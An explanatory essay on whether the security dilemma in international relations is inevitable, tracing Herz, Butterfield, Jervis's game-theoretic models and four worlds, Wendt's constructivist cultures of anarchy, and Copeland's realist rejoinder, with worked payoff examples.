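# Is the Security Dilemma Inevitable? Constructivist and Critical Challenges

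## What is the security dilemma, and why has it been thought inevitable?

The security dilemma, a concept from the study of international relations, is a situation in which one actor's efforts to be safe make others less safe. A state that fears attack builds warships or missiles. Its neighbours cannot be sure what the weapons are for, so they build their own, and the first state ends up with a larger arsenal but no more safety than before. The concept matters because it explains how arms races, and some wars, can happen without an aggressor. Many scholars have argued that states cannot escape the dilemma because they live under anarchy, which in this field means the absence of any authority above states that can protect them or enforce agreements, rather than disorder.

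The United States and Japan were in this position between the world wars. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traces their dilemma to the American conquest of the Philippines. To defend the islands, the United States needed a fleet that could fight in the western Pacific, but such a fleet could also threaten Japan. A Japanese navy strong enough to remove that threat could take the Philippines. On Jervis's account, each government in the 1920s and early 1930s would have accepted the other's security in exchange for its own, and they reached a temporary agreement. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed to leave its Pacific islands other than Hawaii unfortified. Japan could then expect to win only near its own shores, and an American fleet crossing the ocean would have had no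 fortified base to attack from.

At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan asked for 70 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers, and the United States insisted on 60. A Japanese spokesman explained that his people would see even that ten-point gap as room for an attack. This was not a pure security dilemma, since the United States was defending islands it had conquered, and some American officers thought the best solution was to give them up. By 1941 Japan sought control of Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, and Jervis judges that by then the dilemma had become insoluble.

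### Herz and Butterfield

The term "security dilemma" dates from the first years of the nuclear standoff, which John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, treated as the extreme case of something very old. He starts from groups that live side by side and deal with one another but belong to no higher unity. Each group must worry that others will attack, dominate or annihilate it, so it gathers power to escape theirs. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely secure, the groups compete for power in what Herz calls "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

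Herz applied this to individuals and their leaders as well as to states, and he thought the dilemma had arisen wherever such an anarchic society had existed. He describes it in the language of compulsion, with fear driving groups to acquire power and their power compelling others to respond. His formulation does not specify how fast this cycle runs or whether anything can slow it.

Herbert Butterfield (1950), in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, approached the same problem as a historian. He observed that people at war see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, historians often find that each side was half right, one perhaps too wilful and the other perhaps too proud, and that "a terrible predicament" had set them at cross-purposes. Butterfield thought that, with ordinary greed and wilfulness on both sides, some situations were almost guaranteed to end in terrible conflict.

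In *History and Human Relations* (1951), Butterfield called this the "irreducible dilemma". Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler (2008) explain in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* that he meant one set of decision-makers cannot enter into the counter-fear of another. They know that their own intentions are peaceful and cannot see how anyone could take them for a threat. Herz traced the problem to the way groups stand to one another, while Butterfield traced it to the limits of human understanding. Shiping Tang, who later compared the founders, notes that Butterfield did not trace it to anarchy at all. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), Butterfield also saw no prospect that statesmen would overcome their mutual suspicion, a point on which Herz disagreed.

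The reviewer in The Spectator's *Reviews of the Week* objected in 1951 that Butterfield carried Christian charity almost to excess, because the power of bad men is never negligible. The objection is fair, because if one side intends conquest, the other side's fear is accurate and the conflict is not a tragedy of two frightened, well-meaning parties.

### From anarchy to self-help

Herz described the security dilemma as a circle. The American theorist Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), supplied the argument that made it look like a property of the whole system of states. Barry Buzan's *Peace, Power, and Security* (1984) takes its definition of anarchy from Waltz and sets out the reasoning. Each sovereign state claims to be the highest authority on its own territory, so by definition no authority stands over them all. No one is obliged to rescue a state in danger or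 to hold another to its promises. Each state must treat its security as its own responsibility, a condition Waltz and his followers call self-help. Only the actions of other states restrain it, for instance when they join together to balance a strong power.

Buzan adds a reason why anarchy should last. States in a self-help system struggle to survive, and when they succeed in remaining sovereign they also preserve anarchy, although nobody set out to do so. To him, the record up to 1984 seemed to support this. The system had lasted more than three centuries, and its membership had tripled in the previous three decades. It had survived the growth of a world economy and the rising terror of war, and the international organisations that states had founded supported the existing divisions between them instead of undermining them.

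Buzan called war a natural but not inevitable feature of anarchic systems. He held that anarchy does not strictly cause war but creates the conditions in which it is common. Alexander Wendt later denied that the absence of a world government leads necessarily to self-help. Buzan also gave a historical explanation for why the dilemma came to look so intractable. Herz published in the depths of the Cold War, when the view of world politics as a struggle for power seemed to need no defence. And because Herz wrote mainly about the security of individual states, readers did not go on to ask how the wider system might ease the dilemma.

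### Jervis and the two games

Jervis accepted that anarchy makes cooperation hard, but he asked, "why are we not all dead?" If insecurity and arming always fed each other, war should be far more common than it is. To find out what makes the dilemma stronger at some times than at others, he began with two simple games.

The first is the stag hunt, which goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if all of them stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter ranks the outcomes in the same order, from best to worst: we all hunt the stag; I chase a rabbit while the others wait; we all chase rabbits; I wait while someone else chases a rabbit. For states, hunting the stag stands for mutual disarmament and chasing the rabbit for arming. No hunter wants to exploit the others, but one may still leave because another might misunderstand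 the situation, give in to impulse, or doubt a third. Voicing this suspicion gives the others a reason to leave first.

Jervis only ranks the outcomes in order of preference. Assigning them illustrative numbers shows how much trust the game requires. The figures below are one state's payoffs, and its rival's are symmetrical.

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
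| **State arms** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will show restraint. Restraint is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p* on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint does at least as well as arming when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A state that puts the chance at 60 per cent will therefore arm, even though it likes mutual restraint best and believes that the rival will probably show restraint.

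The rival makes the same calculation, so each side's confidence depends on what it thinks the other believes. Mutual restraint and mutual arming can therefore each sustain themselves under the same anarchy and the same payoffs. Each side does what it expects the other to do, and so proves the other's expectation right.

Suppose instead that arming against a restrained rival brings 5 rather than 3, because the armed state can seize territory or dictate terms. Restraint is still worth 4*p*, but arming is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. The two would be equal only if *p* were 2, which is impossible for a probability, so arming is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both sides arm and receive 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 4 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust cannot solve it in a single play, because even a state certain of its rival's restraint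 would do better by arming. Jervis points out that if the game goes on indefinitely, arming is no longer the only rational choice, since a state that exploits its rival today risks losing the benefits of cooperation later.

Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drove the dilemma most strongly, and the stag hunt supports this view. If a state caught disarmed would suffer badly but survive, the 0 becomes 1 and the required confidence falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If being caught disarmed means ruin, the 0 becomes −4 and the required confidence rises to 6/7. Jervis illustrated the point by contrasting Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with a stable government and could wait until an aggressor had shown his intentions. Austria had strong powers on every side and feared that revolution abroad would spread, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours'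 affairs before any danger was plain. The dilemma was acute for Austria but not for Britain, although both lived under the same anarchy.

Making conflict more harmful also discourages arming, but only up to a point. When mutual hostility becomes the worst outcome for both sides, the game becomes "Chicken", in which each side tries to convince the other that it will stand firm, so that the other has to give way.

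All this assumes that leaders consider every outcome in the table. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author ranked three possibilities: Britain builds, Russia builds, or both build. He concluded that Britain had better build, without mentioning the fourth possibility, that neither would.

### Offence, defence and four worlds

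The games treat the payoffs as given. Jervis next asked what sets them, and answered with two variables.

One factor is the balance between offence and defence. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis splits this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. Suppose fifty cents is enough. If one side spends an extra 100 million, the other responds with 50 million, the first responds with 25 million, and the race dies out after a total of about 200 million. If it takes more than a dollar to offset a dollar, each response is larger than the last, and the spiral, the sequence of action and reaction in which mutual fear and armament grow, has no natural end. The second question is whether, with the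 forces it already has, a state does better to strike first or to absorb the blow. When striking first is better, a crisis alone can push a peaceful state into war.

Geography and technology mainly determine the balance between offense and defense. Oceans, rivers and mountains help the defender, as fortifications usually do. Jervis thought that nuclear weapons had much the same effect. No one can defend a city against them, but neither side gains by attacking as long as each can retaliate afterward.

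The other variable is whether observers can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Where they can, a state can protect itself without alarming others, peaceful states can recognise one another, and a state planning a war gives warning when it starts buying offensive weapons. Fortresses are the clearest example of a defensive measure, since they cannot move. Russia's choice of a broader railway gauge than its neighbours' is another, because it slowed any army crossing the border, including Russia's own.

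Many weapons are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that a weapon is one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, but Egypt relied on them to cover its attack on Israel in 1973. Jervis conceded that no simple definition was possible, but he agreed with the British minister Sir John Simon that practical people could recognize the clear cases on either side without an exact dividing line.

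Putting the two variables together gives Jervis his four worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | First world: "doubly dangerous". Peaceful states must behave like aggressors. | Second world: a dilemma, but states may find security policies that are compatible. |
| **Offensive and defensive arms can be told apart** | Third world: no dilemma, but aggression is possible. Aggressors give warning. | Fourth world: "doubly stable". Peaceful states have little to fear. |

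No historical period fits the first world exactly, but Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close. Generals expected short, decisive wars and saw little difference between preparing to attack and preparing to defend. He also said that the fourth world would have existed in the first decade of the twentieth century if leaders had understood the technology they already had, because trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favoured the defender. He therefore placed the same years in the worst world based on what leaders believed, and in the best based on what their weapons could do. Placing them in the best world is not quite consistent with an earlier passage, where he doubted that anyone could have told offensive from defensive forces in Europe for most of the period between 1871 and 1914. Even so, mistaken beliefs worsened the dilemma much more than the weapons did in this case, and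 leaders can correct such beliefs.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

The word "inevitable" can cover three different claims here, and writers on the subject do not always keep them apart.

One claim is that anarchy lasts. Buzan's evidence supports this as well as evidence of that kind can, at least for any period that a government plans for. He concluded only that anarchy is very durable, that it can take different forms, and that its effects need not be harmful.

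Another is that intentions stay uncertain, which Booth and Wheeler call "unresolvable uncertainty". Governments can never be completely sure of the present and future motives of those able to harm them, because weapons are ambiguous and no one can fully know another's mind. Jervis had similarly argued that leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind their successors.

The strongest of the three claims is that rivalry follows, but the other two are not enough to establish it. Uncertainty means that *p* is less than 1. In the stag hunt above, restraint does at least as well as arming whenever *p* is 2/3 or more, so a state can be quite unsure of its rival and still do better by holding back. Getting from uncertainty to rivalry takes a further premise, which Booth and Wheeler find in Barry Posen's advice that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". In the worked example,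 a state following this advice ignores the probabilities and compares only the worst results. Arming can bring no less than 2 and restraint may bring 0, so the state arms, however friendly its rival seems. This decision rule is not foolish when defeat means extinction, but it has drawbacks of its own, and a state can be uncertain about its rival without adopting it.

Realists, who explain world politics chiefly by power and the lack of a central authority (anarchy), disagree about this last claim. They largely agree that anarchy lasts and that intentions stay uncertain. Offensive realists, of whom John Mearsheimer is the best known, hold that rivalry follows as well. They argue that because a state can never rule out a future attack, its best protection is to be stronger than everyone else, and it will take an advantage over others when it can do so without too much harm to itself. They also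 doubt that leaders can measure the balance between offence and defence, or tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, well enough to rely on either. In the example, they think that the payoff for arming against a restrained rival is usually nearer 5 than 3, or that no prudent state can trust its rival enough to reach the threshold.

Defensive realists such as Waltz, Jervis and Charles Glaser think that states mainly want security, and that seeking more power often makes them less secure because others arm or ally against them. Whether rivalry follows depends on geography, technology and what leaders believe, and under some conditions restraint is safer even for a selfish state. The two schools expect similar behaviour in Jervis's first world, where he agrees that peaceful states will act like aggressors, but they disagree about how much of international life resembles it. Jervis thought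 that most periods of history were closest to his second world, in which the dilemma is real but states that want only to keep what they have can quite often find a way to coexist.

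## Does anarchy by itself force states into self-help?

Waltz inferred self-help directly from anarchy. Alexander Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, denied that the conclusion follows. He accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that the states of his day lived in a competitive self-help world, but he disputed the explanation. In his view, the way states treated one another had produced that world, and anarchy had only allowed it. He called his approach constructivist because it treats what states are and what they want as products of their dealings with each other, whereas Waltz took both as given. If Wendt is right, anarchy could last as long as Buzan expected without necessarily leading to rivalry.

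### What anarchy permits

Wendt starts from an earlier book by Waltz, *Man, the State, and War* (1959), in which Waltz wrote that wars occur "because there is nothing to prevent them". That makes anarchy a permissive cause, a condition that lets something happen without bringing it about, as an unlocked door permits a burglary. Waltz then placed the efficient cause, the one that sets events going, in human nature or in the domestic politics of an aggressive state. If something moves state A to attack state B, B must defend itself, but anarchy alone gives neither of them a reason to fight.

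Even in *Man, the State, and War*, as Wendt points out, Waltz slid from the claim that war is always possible under anarchy to the claim that it may break out at any moment. War can remain possible for centuries and still be very unlikely. By 1979, in *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz had rejected explanations from human nature and domestic politics as "reductionist", and the structure of the system seemed to produce self-help on its own, without a predatory state to set it off.

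Waltz's definition of structure has three parts: the principle that orders the system, the division of functions among its members, and the distribution of power. In world politics the ordering principle is always anarchy and all states do much the same things, so only the distribution of power varies. An observer who knew all this would know how strong each state was, but not which states were friends or foes, whether they recognised each other's sovereignty, or whether any of them wanted to overturn the existing order. Wendt notes that American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, although both stand in similar positions next to the United States. Americans likewise saw British missiles differently from Soviet ones.

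A realist can reply that power still explains the friendship between Britain and the United States, because both feared the Soviet Union. This is a reasonable account of how some alliances begin, but it is less able to explain why the United States did not start arming against British missiles once the Soviet Union had gone. Stephen Walt, himself a realist, had already amended Waltz's theory by arguing that states balance against threats and not simply against power. Wendt treats the amendment as a concession, because judgements about threat depend on what governments believe about one another, and those beliefs are not part of the distribution of power.

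### Self-help as an institution

Wendt argues that Waltz's definition leaves out the identities and interests that states hold in relation to each other. A state's identity is its relatively stable understanding of what it is to others, such as an enemy, a rival or a friend. Interests depend on identities. For example, professors have an interest in teaching and research because their role involves both, and they do not have that interest before they take on the role.

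Wendt calls a stable set of identities and interests an institution. An institution exists only because people share certain ideas, but it is real, and no single person can cancel it. Professors would lose their powers if a whole society forgot what a university was, but a single professor who forgot would still be subject to the university's rules and would lose his chance of tenure. Enemies can also form an institution, since two enemies who know what to expect from each other share an understanding just as allies do. Wendt thinks scholars overlook this when they use "institution" to mean cooperation.

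Self-help is an institution in this sense, and he sets it among three security systems, each of which could exist under anarchy:

- In a **competitive** system, states identify negatively with each other, so that one state's gain in security counts as another's loss. They infer intentions from weapons and worry about who gains more. At the extreme, nobody can cooperate for fear of a stab in the back.
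- In an **individualistic** system, states are indifferent to each other's security. They care about how much they gain, and much less about whether others gain more. Cooperation is possible, although each state will be tempted to let the rest carry the cost.
- In a **cooperative** system, states identify positively with each other and treat the security of each as the responsibility of all.

Competitive and individualistic security systems are forms of self-help, but cooperative ones are not. All three lack a government above the states, so anarchy cannot account for the difference.

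Wendt applies the point to the games in the previous section. He objects that theorists who start with states in a stag hunt have assumed a history they don't describe. The hunters are already familiar with desertion, and each already cares only about feeding himself.

### A first meeting

To see how self-help could arise, Wendt imagines states that have never met. Without anything that presupposes contact with others, each state has only a governing organisation and a desire to preserve it. That desire does not determine how the state will try to survive. It might do so by building greater military power than its neighbours or by cooperating with them.

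Two such actors, whom he calls ego and alter, meet for the first time. Neither has a taste for power, glory or conquest, and they have no past quarrel. Ego makes a gesture, such as advancing, retreating, brandishing its weapons or laying them down. Alter cannot see the intention behind the gesture, so it has to infer one from physical facts, such as numbers, noise and direction of movement, and from what it would mean by such a gesture itself. Alter then responds, and ego has to interpret the response. After one exchange, each has a tentative and possibly mistaken expectation of the other. After many exchanges, these expectations settle into a stable idea of what the other is.

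Each state also forms an idea of itself. Wendt takes this from symbolic interactionism, a school of sociology which holds that people learn who they are from how others treat them. If alter treats ego as prey, ego comes to see itself as a state that must look after itself and can trust nobody. If alter shows concern for ego's safety, ego can begin to count alter's safety as part of its own. Security dilemmas arise at this later stage, once each side has learned to read the other's defences as threats.

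Wendt imagines a visit from an alien civilisation. If the aliens arrived with a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, people would define the situation as threatening and respond accordingly. If they came in one ship with what looked like a message of peace, people would stay highly alert but would probably try to reassure them in return. Attacking at once would be foolish, if only because it might turn a dangerous visitor into an enemy. The two cases differ only in the aliens' first gesture. The aliens are equally powerful and unknown in both, and in neither case does any authority stand above the two civilisations.

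Realists will answer that a mistake could be fatal, so a prudent state should assume the worst. Wendt replies that fatal mistakes are possible inside every society too, and that no society could function if its members acted on worst cases. They act on probabilities instead, which they estimate from what others do. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because states have no equivalent of the police, on whom people can usually rely if their trust in a stranger proves misplaced. Part of his reply still holds, though. The absence of police makes a mistake more harmful, but we cannot infer from this how likely a mistake is. As in the stag hunt, the greater harm means that a state needs more confidence before it shows restraint, but it does not make such confidence impossible.

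The story also treats states as if they were persons, which Wendt admits is only suggestive. Hidemi Suganami (2002), in *On Wendt's philosophy*, holds that the state as an agent with intentions can never be more than a useful fiction. This matters in practice because kind treatment may quickly change one person's mind, but a state changes its view of a rival only when enough ministers, officers, party leaders and voters change theirs, and some of them will have built careers on the old view.

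### One aggressor among many

Ego and alter are an easy case because neither wished to conquer anyone. Wendt therefore takes up a counterargument that he calls "straightforward and compelling". Suppose that one state becomes a predator, whether because of human nature, domestic politics or past injury by others. Its neighbours must answer force with force, since those that don't may lose territory or cease to exist. In his words, "One predator will best a hundred pacifists because anarchy provides no guarantees." The argument is powerful because it assumes only that one state is a predator and that nobody can be relied on to stop it.

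Wendt accepts much of the argument that a predatory state can force others into self-help. He agrees that states will defend themselves once a predator has appeared, and that in a world of only two states, the other must adopt self-help or suffer the consequences. But he denies that the mere possibility of a predator forces every state to compete in advance, because that possibility may be remote. He also argues that in a world of many states, whether each must defend itself alone depends on the potential victims' relations with one another when the predator appears.

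If a predatory state appears soon after states first meet, before they have settled relations, the others will defend themselves singly at first and may join together once they see a common danger. If all states already distrust each other, an alliance will be hard to form, and the allies are likely to fall out once they have beaten the predator. But if the others already regard an attack on one as an attack on all, they will defend the victim even when the predator does not threaten them. They will defeat a predator weaker than the group, and their system of mutual defense will survive. Only a predator strong enough to withstand the whole group can bring back balance-of-power politics, now between itself and the group. In 1992 Wendt thought that NATO's members faced a test of this kind, and that whether the end of the Soviet threat revived old fears among them would depend on whether they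 had other reasons to identify with each other's security.

The source of a predator's aggression also matters. If it is purely internal, other states can only compete until someone destroys the predator or it changes from within. If the predator is aggressive partly because others once victimised it, later treatment might change it, and Wendt mentions appeasement and reassurance as possible means. His examples are Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. The German example is a poor choice, because seven years later, in *Social Theory of International Politics*, Wendt himself cited Hitler's reaction to the Munich agreement as a possible case of a state that meets restraint by trying to destroy whoever shows it. Reassurance can encourage even a predator with a grievance, and a government may not learn until late whether it will have that effect.

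In the later book Wendt moved closer to the realists on how self-help began. He accepted much of Jonathan Mercer's criticism, which drew on psychological experiments in which members of a group routinely favoured each other over outsiders. Wendt answered that favouring one's own group is different from attacking another, and that people can also learn to belong to a wider group. But he agreed that this bias makes self-help more likely in a new anarchy. With no institutions, aggressive states would prosper at the expense of the rest, and "one bad apple spoils the barrel". He cites an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, against about 200 today. Many units evidently did not survive, probably in part because they could not play power politics.

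On this view, anarchy combined with human group loyalties and an occasional aggressor usually did produce self-help in early history. The same pressure may not operate now, because it selects for self-help only when states that adapt badly cease to exist. Wendt points out that very few members of the European state system, later the world system, have disappeared since 1648. Weak states survive among strong ones, and defeated great powers such as Germany and Japan have recovered.

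### A prophecy that fulfils itself

Statesmen and scholars often speak of self-help as a fact of nature. Wendt explains this as reification, a term he takes from the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann. People reify a product of human activity when they forget that they made it and treat it as a law of nature or the will of God. Wendt argues that realists do this to self-help. A government that believes the world is a struggle for power will arm, suspect its neighbours and discount their assurances. The neighbours will then have good reason to do the same, and the world will come to look the way realists describe it.

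Jervis's stag hunt already contained a similar idea, since each hunter does what he expects the others to do. Wendt goes further and argues that interaction also changes what each side wants. Hunters who have deserted each other often enough doubt that the others will stay, and they also stop caring whether the others eat.

A realist might accept that self-help is a self-fulfilling prophecy and still expect it to continue, since a government that recognises the prophecy still has armed and suspicious neighbours. Wendt agrees, and he warns that a socially constructed world is not necessarily easy to change. One reason is that a self-help system rewards competition and punishes altruism, so a state that stops competing may not survive. The other is that governments have a stake in their existing identities, because they have made commitments to voters and allies that would be damaging to break.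 Wendt expected the United States to resist threats to its identity as leader of anti-communist crusades more strongly than threats to its identity as a promoter of human rights. He even allows that a realist could use his theory to argue that self-help, once established, is almost impossible to undo.

### Changing identities on purpose

Wendt argues that states have left the worst kind of anarchy behind at least once, by recognising each other's sovereignty. He asks why the United States does not conquer the Bahamas, or Nigeria Togo, or Australia Vanuatu. The weaker side could not prevent it, and he thinks that even sanctions would do the conqueror very little harm. Wendt thinks that the stronger states' lack of interest in such conquests itself needs explaining, and that it comes from having accepted the weaker states' right to exist.

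Cooperation can also change states without anyone intending it. West European governments began to work together for selfish reasons, and Wendt suggested that after four decades they might have come to define their interests partly in common. Such change is slow and requires that the parties not start out as enemies, so it is least likely to work between great powers, where it is most needed.

For them, Wendt proposes a deliberate route, using Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign policy as his example. A state can take this route only when it has met a situation it cannot handle with its old idea of itself, and when the expected drawbacks of changing do not outweigh the rewards. Wendt divides the process into four stages.

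1. **Consensus breaks down.** People inside the state stop agreeing on who they are in relation to the rival, typically because policies built on the old identity have failed.
2. **They re-examine the old ideas.** They ask which practices, including their own, have kept the hostility going. This is reification in reverse: something that looked like a fact of nature turns out to be something that both sides do.
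3. **The state acts differently towards the rival.** New ideas at home are not enough, because the rival's behaviour still props up the old identity. The state therefore has to change the rival too.
4. **The rival responds in kind.** If it rewards the new behaviour, the first state will do more of it, and over time both may come to identify positively with each other's security.

The third stage uses altercasting, which means treating another actor as if it already had the identity one wants it to take on. For example, a teacher might give the class troublemaker the keys to the equipment room. For states, Wendt recommends unilateral steps and binding commitments large enough that the rival cannot easily explain them away. These are meant to remove the rival's excuse for distrust and to treat it as a partner obliged by decency to respond.

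The fourth stage is not guaranteed, because the rival may not reciprocate. If it accepts the concessions and gives nothing back, Wendt says, the first state is left with the "sucker" payoff and the new policy will not last long. Altercasting depends on the rival's response, so the theory does not support the idea that one state can end a security dilemma by thinking differently about it.

### How identity changes the game

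Jervis pointed out that selfish states may cooperate when the game has no fixed end. What they want stays the same, and they will stop cooperating once it no longer benefits them. Wendt claims that long cooperation can also change what states want. He notes that economists might call this "interdependent utilities", meaning that one actor's satisfaction depends partly on how another fares.

A small calculation, which is not Wendt's own, illustrates what this would do. In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, each state gets 4 for mutual restraint and 2 for mutual arming, and if only one arms, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose each state now adds to its own payoff *w* times the other's payoff. A weight of zero represents Wendt's individualistic system, a positive weight the cooperative one, and a negative weight the competitive one.

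Against a restrained rival, restraint is now worth 4 + 4*w*, and arming is worth 5 + 0*w* = 5. Restraint does at least as well when 4 + 4*w* ≥ 5, which means *w* ≥ 1/4. Against an armed rival, restraint is worth 0 + 5*w* and arming is worth 2 + 2*w*, so restraint is better only when 5*w* > 2 + 2*w*, which means *w* > 2/3.

| Weight on the other's payoff | Both restrain | Arm against a restrained rival | Restrain against an armed rival | Both arm | Result |
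|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = −1 | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 | Arming is always better, and mutual restraint gains nothing |
| *w* = 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *w* = 1/2 | 6 | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | Stag hunt: each side does what it expects of the other |
| *w* = 3/4 | 7 | 5 | 3.75 | 3.5 | Restraint is always better |

Mutual restraint is stable at any weight of 1/4 or more, meaning that neither side gains by leaving it. At 1/4, a government gives up an advantage of 1 because taking it would reduce its rival's payoff by 4. Mutual arming is also stable up to a weight of 2/3, so between 1/4 and 2/3 the outcome still depends on trust. At *w* = 1/2, restraint is worth 6*p* + 2.5(1 − *p*) and arming is worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), where *p* is again the estimated chance of the rival's restraint. Restraint therefore does at least as well as arming when *p* is 1/3 or more. Above a weight of 2/3, the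 dilemma disappears because each side restrains itself whatever it expects its rival to do.

Hostility has the opposite effect. In the previous section's stag hunt, mutual restraint is worth 4 + 4*w*, and arming against a restrained rival brings 3. Once *w* falls below −1/4, mutual restraint is worth less than 3, so arming is the better choice whatever the rival does. Two states that needed only a little trust have turned their stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma by learning to enjoy each other's losses, though their weapons and geography have not changed.

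The table applies only when both states change together. If one state has a weight of 3/4 and its rival a weight of zero, the rival arms while the first state still prefers restraint, so the first state gets 0 and the rival gets 5. Wendt's fourth stage has to overcome this danger. The calculation also doesn't show how the weights change, which is the part of his theory that needs historical evidence.

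### Three cultures of anarchy

In the 1999 book, Wendt reworked the three security systems into three cultures, meaning the ideas about violence that the members of a system share. He named each culture after a philosopher and based each on one role.

| Culture | Role | What each side expects of the other | What tends to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hobbesian** | Enemy | Unlimited violence, and no acceptance of one's right to exist | Constant danger of war; weak states disappear; neutrality is very difficult |
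| **Lockean** | Rival | Force in some disputes, but no attempt to destroy or conquer | Limited wars; few states disappear; neutrality is possible |
| **Kantian** | Friend | No force in disputes, and help against outside attack | A security community, in which members no longer expect or prepare for war with each other |

Allies cooperate against a particular threat and expect that they may one day fight each other again, whereas friends expect the relationship to last.

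Wendt also narrowed his idea of self-help. In 1992 he had counted both competitive and individualistic systems as self-help, but now only the Hobbesian culture fully qualified. In a Lockean world, recognition by others helps keep a state safe. Singapore and Monaco flourish although they are far weaker, in relative terms, than the Aztec and Inca empires were. Wendt cites David Strang's finding that, since 1415, states that Europeans recognised as sovereign have survived at a much higher rate than those they did not. Waltz compared the state system to a market, but Wendt observes that a market works only where competitors do not kill one another, so the anarchy Waltz described was Lockean.

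The disagreement is partly about what "self-help" means. A Lockean state must still provide most of its own defence, because rivals that recognise its sovereignty show restraint but nobody is obliged to rescue it. Waltz could fairly still call that self-help. The evidence on survival is harder to dismiss, since the Aztecs and Monaco both lived without a world government, yet the Aztecs were conquered and Monaco survived.

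States can internalize each culture to three degrees. In the first, they follow its rules only because others force them to, in the second because it serves their interests, and in the third because they regard the rules as legitimate and part of who they are. The degree does not depend on how peaceful the culture is. States might keep a Kantian peace merely because nuclear weapons have made war too destructive, which would be peace of the first degree. Enemies might hold to a Hobbesian culture to the third degree because each has come to need the other as an enemy. Armed forces and arms makers on both sides benefit from the rivalry, and a common enemy helps to hold a country together.

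### What could move states from one culture to another

Wendt names four drivers of change: interdependence, common fate, homogeneity and self-restraint. Suganami explains how they are meant to move states from Lockean rivalry to Kantian friendship. Interdependence helps when states deal with each other often and somebody persuades them to see their situation as shared, so that they begin to ask what "we" should do. Common fate, such as a danger to them all, can have the same effect, although this takes much persuasion if the danger is not acute. Homogeneity, or likeness between states, makes it easier for them to see themselves as one group but is not enough by itself.

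All of these drivers fail if states fear that others will exploit them. Self-restraint is the driver that addresses this fear, and a state might come to believe in another's restraint in three ways. The other may have kept the peace for so long that the state takes this for granted. Both may be democracies, which Wendt thinks are strongly disposed to settle disputes with each other peacefully. Or the other may limit its own freedom to act, to its own disadvantage.

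Suganami finds these ideas plausible enough to deserve testing against history, which he notes Wendt did not do. They describe what could happen but do not explain any particular transition. Wendt offers no comparable account of how states moved from the Hobbesian to the Lockean culture, though he says this has already happened. Suganami is also troubled that inequalities of power and differences of culture hardly figure in the scheme. This matters particularly for self-restraint, because a weak state that restrains itself takes a much larger risk than a strong one.

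Wendt argues that the more deeply states have absorbed a culture, the harder it is to change, although his theory is often read as optimistic. A world of enemies held together by shared belief will therefore outlast one held together by force alone. He remarks that realists should be the ones who expect cultural change to be easy, since they think shared ideas matter little. He also doesn't think progress towards the Kantian culture is inevitable. He does think states are unlikely to slide back from a culture they have fully absorbed, much as democracies have almost never taken the vote away from people who had it. But he makes a wide exception for outside shocks, which include invasions and revolutions inside member states, and a revolution can turn a state into a predator.

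How much this matters for policy depends on two questions Wendt left open in 1992. One is whether dealings between states shape their identities more than domestic politics does, since he deliberately set domestic politics aside. The other is how quickly settled identities can change. He conceded that if they change too slowly for any government to expect to see the result, it may be reasonable to treat them as fixed, as realists do.

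## Does uncertainty about intentions make the dilemma unavoidable after all?

Realists can accept Wendt's claim that states learn to be enemies or friends and still hold that states must compete. On this view, the origin of a state's aims does not matter if its neighbours cannot find out what those aims are. The American political scientist Dale Copeland (2000), in *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism*, built his review of Wendt's 1999 book around this point. Wendt had argued that realists implicitly assume that some states are aggressive, because contented states would have little to fight over. Copeland answered that realists need no actual aggressor, since two states that want only security may fight because neither can be sure that the other wants only security.

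Copeland's review, which Stefano Guzzini and Anna Leander reprinted in *Constructivism and International Relations* (2005), also bases an objection on Wendt's own scheme. Wendt allows that states may be following a culture's rules only out of fear or self-interest, so a government with a well-behaved neighbour cannot tell whether that neighbour is a friend or an enemy waiting for an opportunity. States also have reasons to deceive each other, which Wendt does not discuss.

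Future intentions are even harder to judge than present ones. Wendt set domestic politics aside, while other constructivists study how states change from within. Copeland argues that if states can change this way, diplomacy has only limited influence over what a neighbour will become. A declining state must consider what its neighbour could do to it later, under a government with different aims, so it has to watch the balance of power even when relations are good.

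Uncertainty about intentions is always present, so it cannot by itself explain why only some pairs of states arm against each other. Copeland attributes the difference to changes in relative power and expects the most trouble when one state is losing ground to another. Wendt would add that even a large gap in power, such as the one between Germany and Denmark, may not matter if neither state could contemplate war with the other.

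### Why intentions are hard to read

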